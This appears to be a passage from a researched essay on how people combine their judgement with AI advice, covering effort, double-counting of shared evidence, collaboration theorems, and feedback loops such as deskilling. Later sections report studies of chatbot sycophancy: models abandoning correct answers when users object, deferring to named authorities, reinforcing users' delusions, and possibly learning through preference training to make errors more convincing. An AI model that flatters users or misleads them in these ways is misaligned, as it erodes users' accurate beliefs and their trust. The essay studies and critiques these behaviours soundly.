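Incentives and feedback improved every score, but motivated people did so much better alone that an assistant that was right half the time no longer helped them on average. The 53% is only a rough estimate because each person solved just one puzzle without AI.

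The experiment can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback. In the film experiments, people were paid but got no feedback, and the payments did less to restore accuracy. This is only weak evidence that feedback matters, because the tasks and payments were also different.

### Does a better AI make people try less?

A person who knows that an AI is usually right has less reason to keep looking. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter judged 44 job applications, deciding whether each candidate was good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested numeracy, so Dell'Acqua knew which judgements were right.

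Each recruiter had either no AI or one that was right about 75% of the time, right about 85% of the time, or almost perfect. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. Everyone practised on 12 applications with feedback, and the other 32 counted.

Recruiters without AI averaged 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 85% AI took about as long, and those with the 75% AI took about ten seconds longer. So recruiters put in less effort with the better AI than with the worse one, but not noticeably less than they would have alone. All the groups clicked to see more information about equally often.

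HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* reports that recruiters with the worse AI outperformed those with the better one. They did so on a score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, although the difference was only borderline significant. Recruiters made the correct decision about 72% of the time without AI, 75% with the worse AI and 74% with the better one, and the difference between the last two could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5).

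Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the better AI would have scored 85% by accepting all its recommendations. Using their own judgement lowered their score by about 11 points, so even if they were paying too little attention, they would have done better by relying on the AI more. Collins also doubts that another experiment would find the same difference between the two AIs. The instructions for the better AI included warmer praise as well as a higher accuracy figure, so it's unclear what the recruiters were responding to.

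### When is it reasonable to stop?

Everyone has to stop looking at some point, and most first answers are right. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, gives 10% to 15% as a typical estimate of the diagnostic error rate. One more check is worthwhile only if:

**chance the answer is wrong × chance the check would correct it × cost of the error > cost of the check**

Suppose a diagnosis has a 10% chance of being wrong, another test would correct half of such errors, and missing a disease is 100 times as bad as having the test. The test's expected benefit is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 times its burden, so the doctor should order it. If the symptoms fit so well that the chance of error is only 1%, the expected benefit falls to 0.5 times the burden, and she should stop.

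She will then be wrong about one such patient in a hundred. A reviewer who saw only that case might accuse her of premature closure, although her decision was sensible given what she knew. Graber and colleagues studied only errors, so their study can't show how often doctors stopped just as early and were right. AHRQ PSNet also warns that hindsight can distort judgements about diagnostic errors. An alternative looks more reasonable after an autopsy has confirmed it.

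The participants in the film experiments have a similar defence. The payment rule made answering worthwhile if they were more than 50% sure, and with AI their average confidence was well above that, so they were right to answer given what they believed. Their mistake was being so confident. Without AI or incentives, average confidence (29.6) was close to the share of correct answers (28%), but with AI it was 75.9 and only 10% of answers were correct. That mistake may have been understandable, because nobody had told them that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong.

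The people who solved puzzles with incentives and feedback are harder to defend. They could check an answer like "ten cents" with a few seconds of arithmetic, and the feedback gave them repeated chances to notice that the AI was unreliable. They rejected more of the AI's wrong answers, as the rule would predict, but still accepted 57.7% of them. Some probably tried and failed to see the mistake, since motivated people without AI also missed about a third of the puzzles. Shaw and Nave say that surrender isn't inherently irrational, because deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

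Stopping can also make sense for the person but lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua shows this with a mathematical model. In a simplified version, a recruiter gets 1 point for a correct decision and loses 0.1 points for checking a candidate thoroughly, which always reveals the truth. If the AI is right 80% of the time, accepting its answer earns 0.8 points on average and checking earns 0.9, so the recruiter checks and is always right. If the AI improves to 95%, accepting earns 0.95, so the recruiter stops checking and is wrong 5% of the time.

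The better AI has made the decisions worse, even though the recruiter has acted rationally and is better off. This result depends on checking being very reliable. The real recruiters' checking wasn't, since they were right only 72% of the time without AI. But where a careful check would catch most errors, the person who skips it saves effort, while an employer or a patient may suffer most of the harm.

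## Why does agreement between person and machine prove less than it seems?

A radiologist sees a faint shadow on a scan and suspects a tumour. She opens the AI's report, which marks the same shadow as a possible tumour, and becomes much more confident. But if the AI relied on that shadow too, its agreement adds little evidence, because the shadow may be a harmless scar that misled them both.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much a second opinion can add. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. After two independent flags, it is 83.1%.

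Now suppose the same harmless shadows tend to mislead both the doctor and the AI. If the AI also flags 10% of the healthy patients whom the doctor wrongly flagged, rather than 1%, the chance that a patient flagged by both is ill is about 33%. If it flags half of them, the chance is about 9%. The doctor can't tell from the agreement alone which rate applies.

Overlap is the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has. It ranges from 0, when all of that evidence is new to the person, to 1, when none of it is. Correlation neglect here means counting the shared evidence twice. A chatbot's agreement also adds no new evidence if it agrees only because its user has already stated an opinion.

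### Do people really count evidence twice?

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested people who knew exactly how their evidence overlapped. Participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, had made independent estimates. In one task their estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and one group saw those four numbers.

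The other group saw A's estimate of 12, followed by the average of A's estimate with each of the others: 10.5, 11 and 6. This group had the same information as the first, because they could work out the original estimates. For example, if 10.5 is the average of 12 and another number, the other number is 9. The best estimate for both groups was therefore 7.75, the average of the original four. Someone who averaged the four numbers shown to the second group would answer 9.88, because A's high estimate is part of all of them. The median answers were 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

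The two groups' answers differed significantly, in the expected direction, in nine of the ten tasks. Participants with overlapping numbers earned about €2.70 less, almost half of what people typically earned for accuracy. On a scale from 0 (allowing fully for the overlap) to 1 (ignoring it), Enke and Zimmermann report a median of 0.68 for this group and 0.05 for the other. Most people were close to one end or the other. Tripling the payments made people spend longer on the tasks but didn't reduce the error.

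A doctor with one AI has only two opinions to combine, and people handled that case well. When participants saw one computer's estimate and the average of that estimate and a second computer's, the error essentially disappeared. But that average was also the best estimate, so people could do well by copying it. When other participants received four messages built from the same two estimates, some of the error returned, even though the task needed no extra arithmetic. The error also shrank when tasks alternated between overlapping and separate information, which drew attention to the difference.

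So the experiment doesn't prove that a doctor will double-count a single AI's opinion. But its participants had an exact description of the overlap and had to pass a quiz on it before they started. A radiologist usually doesn't know which features of an image produced the AI's answer, so she has to notice the overlap and guess how large it is.

### Radiologists who shared an X-ray with an AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found signs of the same mistake among 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays, which they saw alone, with an AI's probabilities for various conditions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Some read the same patients' X-rays with and without the AI, at least two weeks apart. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured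 accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. The radiologists did move their own probabilities towards the AI's. The predictions helped when the AI was very confident and did harm when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain and harmed those who were confident. Clinical history, which the AI had not seen, did improve the diagnoses.

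The researchers found that two mistakes best explained this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that the AI would still help if radiologists only gave its evidence too little weight, but ignoring the overlap can make its advice harmful in some cases. They calculate that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

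The evidence for double-counting here is indirect. The researchers inferred it from how well a model fitted the radiologists' answers, and a different mistake might produce similar answers. The AI also dated from 2019, so the comparison with 78% of radiologists is weak evidence about current systems.

### How double-counting changes a decision

Double-counting can make people wrong as well as overconfident. Suppose a radiologist has nine equally good clues, of which five point to a tumour and four don't. The AI has used only two of the nine, and both point away from a tumour. If she adds its opinion to her own, she counts those two clues twice. The count becomes six against a tumour and five for it, so she abandons a correct diagnosis. Double-counting will sometimes correct a wrong diagnosis, but on average it does harm because it gives equally good clues unequal weight.

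Amin and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model in February 2026, for people who estimate a quantity. The same researchers also modelled yes-or-no decisions in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which gives the person and the machine an evidence score each. The score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence is if the answer is yes than if it is no. A positive score favours yes, and a score of zero favours neither answer. If two pieces of evidence are independent, the right way to combine them is to add their scores.

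The person answers yes if this sum is positive:

**combined score = *w*<sub>H</sub> × person's score + *w*<sub>A</sub> × machine's score**

The weights depend on how strong the person's evidence (τH) and the machine's evidence (τA) typically are, on the overlap λ, and on two facts about the person. Awareness, α, runs from 0 for someone who ignores the overlap to 1 for someone who judges it correctly. Trust, β, is 1 for someone who takes the machine's score at face value and lower for someone who discounts it. Then:

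***w*<sub>H</sub> = (τH − αλτA) / (τH − α²λ²τA)**

***w*<sub>A</sub> = β × τH(1 − αλ) / (τH − α²λ²τA)**

When α and β are both 1, these are the best possible weights, and the pair is at least as accurate as either member alone. When α is 0, the weights are 1 and β regardless of the overlap, so the person gives an AI that repeats her own evidence the same weight as one that adds new evidence.

For someone who ignores the overlap and trusts the AI fully, the strength of the pair's signal is:

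**(τH + τA) / √(2(τH + τA + 2λτA))**

The top line measures the pull towards the right answer and the bottom line measures the noise. The overlap appears only in the bottom line, so more overlap always makes this pair less accurate. The pair's accuracy is Φ of the result, where Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For one member working alone, the signal strength is √(τ/2).

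The table takes a person with τH = 1, who is right 76.0% of the time alone, and an overlap of 0.8.

| Machine's strength, τA | Machine alone | Pair, overlap ignored | Pair, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.8% | 75.6% | 76.1% |
| 0.25 | 63.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| 1.2 | 78.1% | 77.8% | 78.1% |

The machine is five points more accurate in the second row than in the first, but the pair is slightly less accurate. The better machine gives the person more evidence to count twice, and too little new evidence to make up for the double counting.

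The loss is small. If the person trusts the machine fully but not excessively, the formula never puts the pair more than about 1.4 points below the person alone, whatever their strengths and overlap. Larger losses need another cause, such as excessive trust or an AI whose scores are stronger than its evidence supports.

### When the pair, the person or the machine does best

With an overlap of 0.8 and full trust, the person alone does best if the machine's strength is below 0.6 (about 71% accuracy). The pair does best if the machine's strength is between 0.6 and about 1.16 (roughly 78% accuracy). Above that, the machine alone does best, because the person's input mostly worsens the machine's better answer.

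More generally, someone who ignores the overlap risks impairment only if λ is greater than 1 − β/2. For a person with full trust, that means an overlap above one half. The pair then becomes less accurate than the person whenever the machine's strength is below:

**τH × (β + 2λ − 2) / β**

As overlap increases, the range in which the pair does best shrinks from both ends. The range vanishes when overlap reaches 1, and either the person or the machine should then decide alone. Amin and colleagues find a similar pattern for estimating quantities, but there the range vanishes before overlap reaches 1.

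In both models, a stronger AI doesn't reduce the overlap if it improves by drawing more clues at random from the same pool, because it picks up familiar and unfamiliar clues in the same proportions as before. A new source of evidence, such as a different kind of scan, could change the overlap, and so could training an AI specifically to supply what people lack.

Ignoring overlap can also distort confidence without affecting accuracy. When the person and the machine are equally strong (τA = 1 in the table), the best weights are equal, so adding the scores gives the right answer as often as the best weighting would. But with an overlap of 0.8, the total is 1.8 times what it should be. If the evidence supports 75% confidence, the person will feel about 88% sure.

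In the same example, two judges who are each right 76% of the time and have independent evidence are right about 91% of the time when they agree. With an overlap of 0.8, that falls to about 81%. They also agree much more often, in about 84% of cases instead of 64%. They may therefore seem to confirm each other constantly, though an answer they agree on is only five percentage points more likely to be right than either judge's answer alone.

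### Why distrust can help

People who ignore overlap can do better if they also trust the machine too little, because the two mistakes can cancel out. In the table's second row, the best weights count the machine's score exactly a quarter as much as the person's. So someone who ignores overlap but discounts every machine score by three-quarters reaches the best possible 76.2%.

The same discount lowers accuracy with a stronger machine. At τA = 1, a person with a trust of one quarter scores 76.8% instead of 77.2%. Lower trust protects people from weak, repetitive machines, but it also lets a strong machine outperform the pair sooner. Telling staff to trust AI more, or less, can therefore be bad advice for some tools.

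Kong and colleagues estimated how much people trust AI by reanalysing ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They used the records of 315 people who first answered alone and stated their confidence, then talked to either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. They kept the 2,199 conversations in which the AI recommended a definite answer.

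AI assistance raised people's accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%, yet they gave the AI's evidence only 28.5% of the ideal weight. People using GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. People using Llama were right 79.5% of the time, compared with 78.7% for Llama alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

People could gain a lot from the AI's advice even though they discounted it heavily, because its scores were often very large. If the AI got a question right on every attempt, its score was about 5.3, compared with about 1.3 for a person who felt very confident. Even discounted to 28.5%, a score of 5.3 is about 1.5, enough to outweigh the person's. People followed GPT-4o in about 70% of disagreements.

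The researchers also simulated a rule that chose between the two answers using the person's confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in about 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the real participants. Kong and colleagues think the participants did better because they could read Llama's answers and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do.

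I would be a little unfair to call all of the discounting a mistake.

The researchers measured the AI's evidence by how often it got each question right in up to 50 attempts. Participants saw only one conversation, not this record, so they had good reason to be cautious.

ChatBench is also a weak test of double-counting, because there was little overlap to count twice. The estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and ranged from close to zero in moral reasoning to about 0.20 in mathematics. The data rule out people ignoring the overlap completely, but they don't show how aware of it people were. The radiologists also gave their AI too little weight, but they looked at the same X-ray as the AI and gained nothing on average from its help. That contrast fits the model, although the ChatBench participants also had much more to gain, since they were right only 61% of the time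 on their own.

### Can a pair do worse than both its members?

In Kong and colleagues' model, a person who gives both scores fixed positive weights and ignores their overlap can make the pair worse than the person or worse than the machine, but not worse than both. If the two scores are rescaled so that each has a noise of 1, then added with weights *u* and *v*, the pull towards the right answer is at least (*u* + *v*) times the weaker member's signal strength. The noise is at most *u* + *v*, which it reaches only if the two scores always move together. The ratio of pull to noise is therefore at least the weaker member's signal strength.

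To do worse with the machine than either would alone, a person has to follow it in the wrong cases and override it in the wrong cases. Dr Bose, from the invented example of three doctors, does this. Suppose his task is a yes-or-no question and he never changes his answer when the machine agrees with it. Alone, he is right in 85 cases that the machine gets wrong, and it is right in 135 cases that he gets wrong. He switches to the machine's answer in 75 of the 85 cases where he was right, but in only 63 of the 135 where the machine was right. If he had tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, he would have scored between his own 85% and the machine's 90%, but he scored 83.8%.

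Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no rule like averaging the two probabilities or going with whoever is more confident can always prevent this. Their theorem covers yes-or-no decisions in which each member gives a calibrated probability, a fixed rule determines the answer from those probabilities alone, and the members' opinions may be related in any way. Under these conditions, a rule that never does worse than the less accurate member must, in practice, always follow the same member.

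The only real exception is when the other member is completely certain. A calibrated member who gives a probability of 0% or 100% is always right, so a rule can safely follow that answer, but a probability of 95% is not enough.

A small example, built using the proof's method, shows what can go wrong. A doctor and a machine assess 18 patients. In each row of the table, the doctor gives the first probability for half the patients and the machine gives it for the other half.

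| Patients | One member's probability of illness | The other's | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 75% | 100% | All ill |
| 2 | 33% | 100% | All ill |
| 4 | 75% | 33% | All healthy |

Both members are calibrated. Each gives 75% to eight patients, six of whom are ill, and 33% to three patients, one of whom is ill. Each member alone classifies 15 of the 18 patients correctly. But the average of their two probabilities is above 50% for every patient, so averaging classifies everyone as ill and is correct for only 14. Going with the more confident member gives the same result.

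The rule fails because a member's probability can be right on average but wrong in the cases where the other member gives a particular answer. When one member gives 75% and the other 33%, none of the patients is ill. Someone could learn this from records of past cases, but not from the two probabilities alone. Peng and colleagues conclude that reliable collaboration needs either independent opinions or knowledge of how the members' answers and errors are related.

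The theorem shows that every such rule fails in some possible situation, not that it fails often. Adding scores is safer in Kong and colleagues' model because its bell curves exclude patterns like the one in the table. The theorem also depends on counting right and wrong answers. If accuracy is instead measured by the squared error of the probabilities given, the average of the members' probabilities is never worse than the less accurate member's.

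In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that once the correlation between two team members' errors passes a certain threshold, no rule based on their answers and confidence can beat the better member. They tested this on 4,000 pairings of people and AI models that had classified the same images into 16 categories. Combining the answers improved accuracy by an average of 4.2 points in pairings below the threshold. Above it, the average gain was 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

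The data support the general idea better than an exact threshold. The threshold formula is an approximation for members who are barely better than chance, so a hospital can't use it to determine how much correlation is too much for skilled radiologists. A strict cut-off is also hard to reconcile with Kong and colleagues' model, in which two equally strong members can gain from adding their scores at any overlap below 1, although the gain becomes tiny near 1.

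### What the models leave out

Kong and colleagues assume that working with a machine doesn't change the person's own evidence. But a radiologist who sees the AI's marks first may search the rest of the image less carefully. If she does, some of what she regards as her own judgement comes from the machine, and she misses evidence she would have found alone. The loss could be much larger than the 1.4 points that double-counting can cause.

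The model also assumes that the machine's score is an accurate measure of its evidence. A language model that sounds equally sure of good and bad answers doesn't provide such a score, and no fixed weight can fully correct for that. People don't use fixed weights either. They may accept an AI's advice on one case and dismiss it on the next because of how it was worded.

These calculations also leave out conversation, which could make a pair perform better than they suggest. An AI might highlight a detail the radiologist had overlooked, and she might then make a diagnosis that neither had reached alone. Guo and colleagues exclude such exchanges from their limits for this reason.

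Finally, overlap in these models means shared clues, but people and machines can also share mistakes. An AI trained on radiologists' past diagnoses may have learned to misread a certain kind of scar the same way they do. It could then agree with a radiologist because both misread the scar, even if they looked at different images of the patient.

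## Do the two sides' weaknesses strengthen each other with use?

Repeated use could worsen the errors of people and machines in three ways. In a conversation, a model may agree with its user, who becomes more certain and presses the same view harder. In training, people may reward convincing answers, so the next model's answers convince them more often. Over months, people who rely on a machine may get out of practice and then need it more.

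A loop like this can strengthen an error without spiralling. Suppose a model's first agreement moves a user 10 points towards a wrong answer, the next moves them 5 more, then 2.5, and so on. The shift levels off at 20 points. If each round passes on a share *g* of the previous round's increase, and *g* is below 1, then:

**total shift = first shift / (1 − *g*)**

If *g* is 1 or more, the shift keeps growing until something else stops it. Researchers would therefore have to follow a loop through several rounds to show that a spiral exists, but most have measured one link at a time.

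### When the model agrees with its user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put agreeing with or pleasing its user ahead of accuracy. The best-known early measurements come from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which found it in all five chatbots tested. In one test, the researchers replied to the chatbot's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early studies of this kind, chat models dropped between 10% and 80% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording.

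Researchers have only recently tested how this agreement affects users. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out a rule governing sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers were even. Participants guessed the rule, rated how likely their guess was to be right, and received another set from GPT-5.1, then repeated the process.

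A typical guess is "even numbers that go up by two". If a chatbot replies with 8-10-12, the example follows the rule but also fits the guess, so it can't reveal the mistake. The table shows how the results depended on the way the chatbot chose its examples.

| Chatbot's examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
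| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot, no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot's results were close to those of the version designed to confirm people's guesses. Most people who saw random examples didn't find the rule either, but they learned that their first guess was probably wrong.

A perfectly logical user could make the same mistake. Suppose a narrow rule allows 10 sets of numbers and a broad one allows 100, including those 10. If the chatbot picks at random from the sets that the true rule allows, a set that fits both is ten times as likely under the narrow rule, and two such sets favor the narrow rule by a hundred to one. But if the chatbot picked the sets to match the user's guess, they would have appeared under either rule, so they don't help tell the rules apart. A user who treats them as random picks has in effect counted their own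 opinion again, much as people double-count evidence they share with a machine.

The puzzle suits this effect because people's first guesses tend to be narrower than the rule, and examples that fit a guess teach people least when the guess is too narrow. The experiment also had no group working without a chatbot, so it can't show whether people did worse with the default chatbot than they would have alone.

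In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did include such a group and got a more reassuring result. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or didn't, and then decided. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it. Of 249 researchers who had made predictions about the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push participants further apart.

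A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less than the ordinary version did, but still didn't push them further apart than people without a chatbot. On tasks with a right answer, the ordinary version improved accuracy slightly.

Even slanted advice can contain facts and opposing arguments that the user hadn't considered, and people's choices converged more when the chatbot offered more of these. The matching examples in the number puzzle contained almost nothing new. Agreement therefore seems to do the most harm when it replaces information that would have corrected the user. Default chatbots raised confidence in both experiments, but people's answers improved only in the second.

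In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, ranging from one told to put accuracy first to one told to put agreement first. The version made no significant difference to how often people changed their minds, but with about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. People who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to become less confident than those who talked to the default one.

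These conversations were short, but the worst reported cases developed over weeks. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, many of whom had developed delusions while using chatbots. A statistical model in which person and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which only the person influenced the chatbot. A person's delusional message affected the chatbot's replies strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's effect on the person was weaker but lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest average influence, so once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep endorsing it.

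This evidence comes closest to showing a whole loop in conversation. But most of the 19 people came from a support group for those who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so their logs are weak evidence about ordinary users. We also can't tell from the logs what these people would have believed without a chatbot. A worsening illness could have changed both what they wrote and how the chatbot replied.

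Theorists disagree about whether knowing the danger protects people. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which even an ideal reasoner can spiral into a false belief, and neither limiting the chatbot to true statements nor warning the user fully prevents this. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, users who know how slanted a chatbot usually is can correct for it, and go wrong only when the slant is greater than they expect. The models probably differ because users can't learn from a general warning how much to discount a particular answer. They might learn this from experience, and people who used AI at least weekly did converge more in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

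People may also lose contact with those who would disagree with them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. Discussing personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI consistently made people feel good, but they became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. By the end, they were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family.

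### Do models give way to rank?

If a model defers to senior people, its agreement is least informative for the users who already meet the least disagreement. Yao and colleagues tested for such deference in 13 versions of open models, taken from different stages of training. They put a sentence before a multiple-choice question, such as one stating that a professor in the field had chosen answer B, and measured how far the model's probabilities moved towards B.

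Every model shifted its answers more for the professor than for an unreliable source, even after pretraining alone. The tendency to give way when a user objected came from further training. Pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training dropped them more often. When the objection named another answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones, which looks more like compliance than reconsideration.

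A user's own claim to expertise may matter less. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models yielded equally to users who described themselves as beginners, intermediate or advanced. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) argues that such labels carry no social rank and that models may discount a claim anyone can type. Its tests attributed opinions to a third person with a relevant title, such as a board-certified physician. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that models' answers shifted more as the endorser's stated expertise rose, and that the models became more confident in errors that experts endorsed.

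*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that mentioning a relevant profession raised a measure of how expert the model represents its user to be, although this doesn't show that the answers changed. The evidence is stronger for named authorities. A trainee who types that the consultant suspects pneumonia may therefore get the consultant's opinion back with seemingly independent support.

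Models can also rely too much on other software. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models to look for security flaws in code, with notes from an automated analyser. Some notes falsely listed a missing safety check as present, and others listed an existing check as missing. The models could disprove either kind by reading the code.

A model called deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed pieces of code when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same code. Four of seven models in a later round lost between 13 and 19 points, though some models in the study lost nothing. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. They helped deepseek-chat, which correctly cleared 79% of the repaired code with false alarms and 67% with true notes. The alarms led it to look for the check and find it.

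Like the unannounced events in the flight experiments, an all-clear gives a model no such reason to look. Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Having deepseek-chat check each note in a separate step raised its accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

### Training on what people approve

Developers often use people's preferences to train a model. Raters compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training makes high-scoring answers more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) If all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another, their result simplifies to:

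**new odds of agreeing = old odds × e<sup>β × reward gap</sup>**

The reward gap is how much higher the agreeing answers score, and β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 40% of the time, and β times the gap is 1. The odds of agreeing rise from 0.67 to 1.81, which means the model agrees 64% of the time. If raters favour correction by the same amount, the rate falls to about 20%. If they favour agreement but the model starts at 1%, the rate rises only to 2.7%, so good knowledge at the start offers some protection.

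Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on many questions that contained a user's mistake. For each question, the models scored 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, so the ratings reduced sycophancy on most questions.

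Users' ratings can favor less accurate models. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the models in Naveed and Fain's study, the default version scored 59.6% on factual questions and the accuracy-first version scored 81.9%. Yet participants rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the default. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people said they were 13% more likely to return to a sycophantic model for similar questions.

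But people seem to want only so much agreement. Participants in Naveed and Fain's study didn't rate the deliberately sycophantic versions above the default, and those in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Users may therefore push developers towards about the present level of sycophancy, but not much beyond it.

Developers can make a model too eager to please, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, so the company released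 it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The case shows that users' approval can favour a worse model and that outside criticism can interrupt this process, although OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

However, preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

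The origin of sycophancy is still unclear, because Yang and colleagues found that pretrained models gave way to objections more often than finished models did, while Yao and colleagues found the opposite. The two studies also used different tests. Yang and colleagues used up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals and had another model grade the written replies, while Yao and colleagues used a single objection and read the model's answer directly.

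The example answers used to train models could also create a loop. OpenAI says that people or existing models write the examples it uses, so a new model could learn to be agreeable from an older model's answers, even if nobody rated them. This is an inference, and none of these studies tracked whether agreeableness carries over from one generation of models to the next.

More worryingly, training a model on human approval may make its wrong answers harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested this and found that people approved a model's wrong answers more often after it was trained this way. The false-positive rate rose by 24% on questions about long texts and 18% on programming tasks.

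In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that errors in the set-up may explain much of this. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, says the code cut the texts so short that the model usually couldn't have known the answer. The reward model didn't see the text at all, so it could reward only answers that sounded right. When the critics supplied the full texts and used a newer model, training raised accuracy along with the reward.

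They fixed only one version of the reading task and did not repeat the part with human judges. They also doubt that the errors explain most of the programming result. Wen's team replied that many developers shorten texts in this way, and that real raters often lack time to check a long source. That is a fair point about poorly informed raters, but it means the experiment can't show what ordinary training does when raters can check the answers. The link from approval to more convincing errors is plausible, but the evidence for it is one disputed experiment.

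Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot came closer to testing a full loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). People judged whether a group of faces looked happier or sadder on average, and chose "sad" slightly too often, about 53% of the time. An AI trained on their answers chose it about 65% of the time. Other people who then worked with this AI became more biased as they continued, and more so than people who saw answers from other humans. Working with an accurate AI improved people's judgement. The experiment passed the bias once from people to an AI and then to other people. For the bias to keep growing, an AI trained on the second group's answers would have to be more biased still.

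### Losing practice

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that operators lose the skills that automation takes over. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of this for medical AI, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025). That study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the tool. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 done in the three months before the tool arrived and 22.4% of the 648 done in the three months after.

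Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so the season, a change in the patients or some other trend could explain it. The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for some differences, but they could not rule out others.

Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have been as capable as before but had got used to the marks, and so searched less carefully when none appeared. That would still harm patients, but doctors could probably recover from it faster than from a loss of skill.

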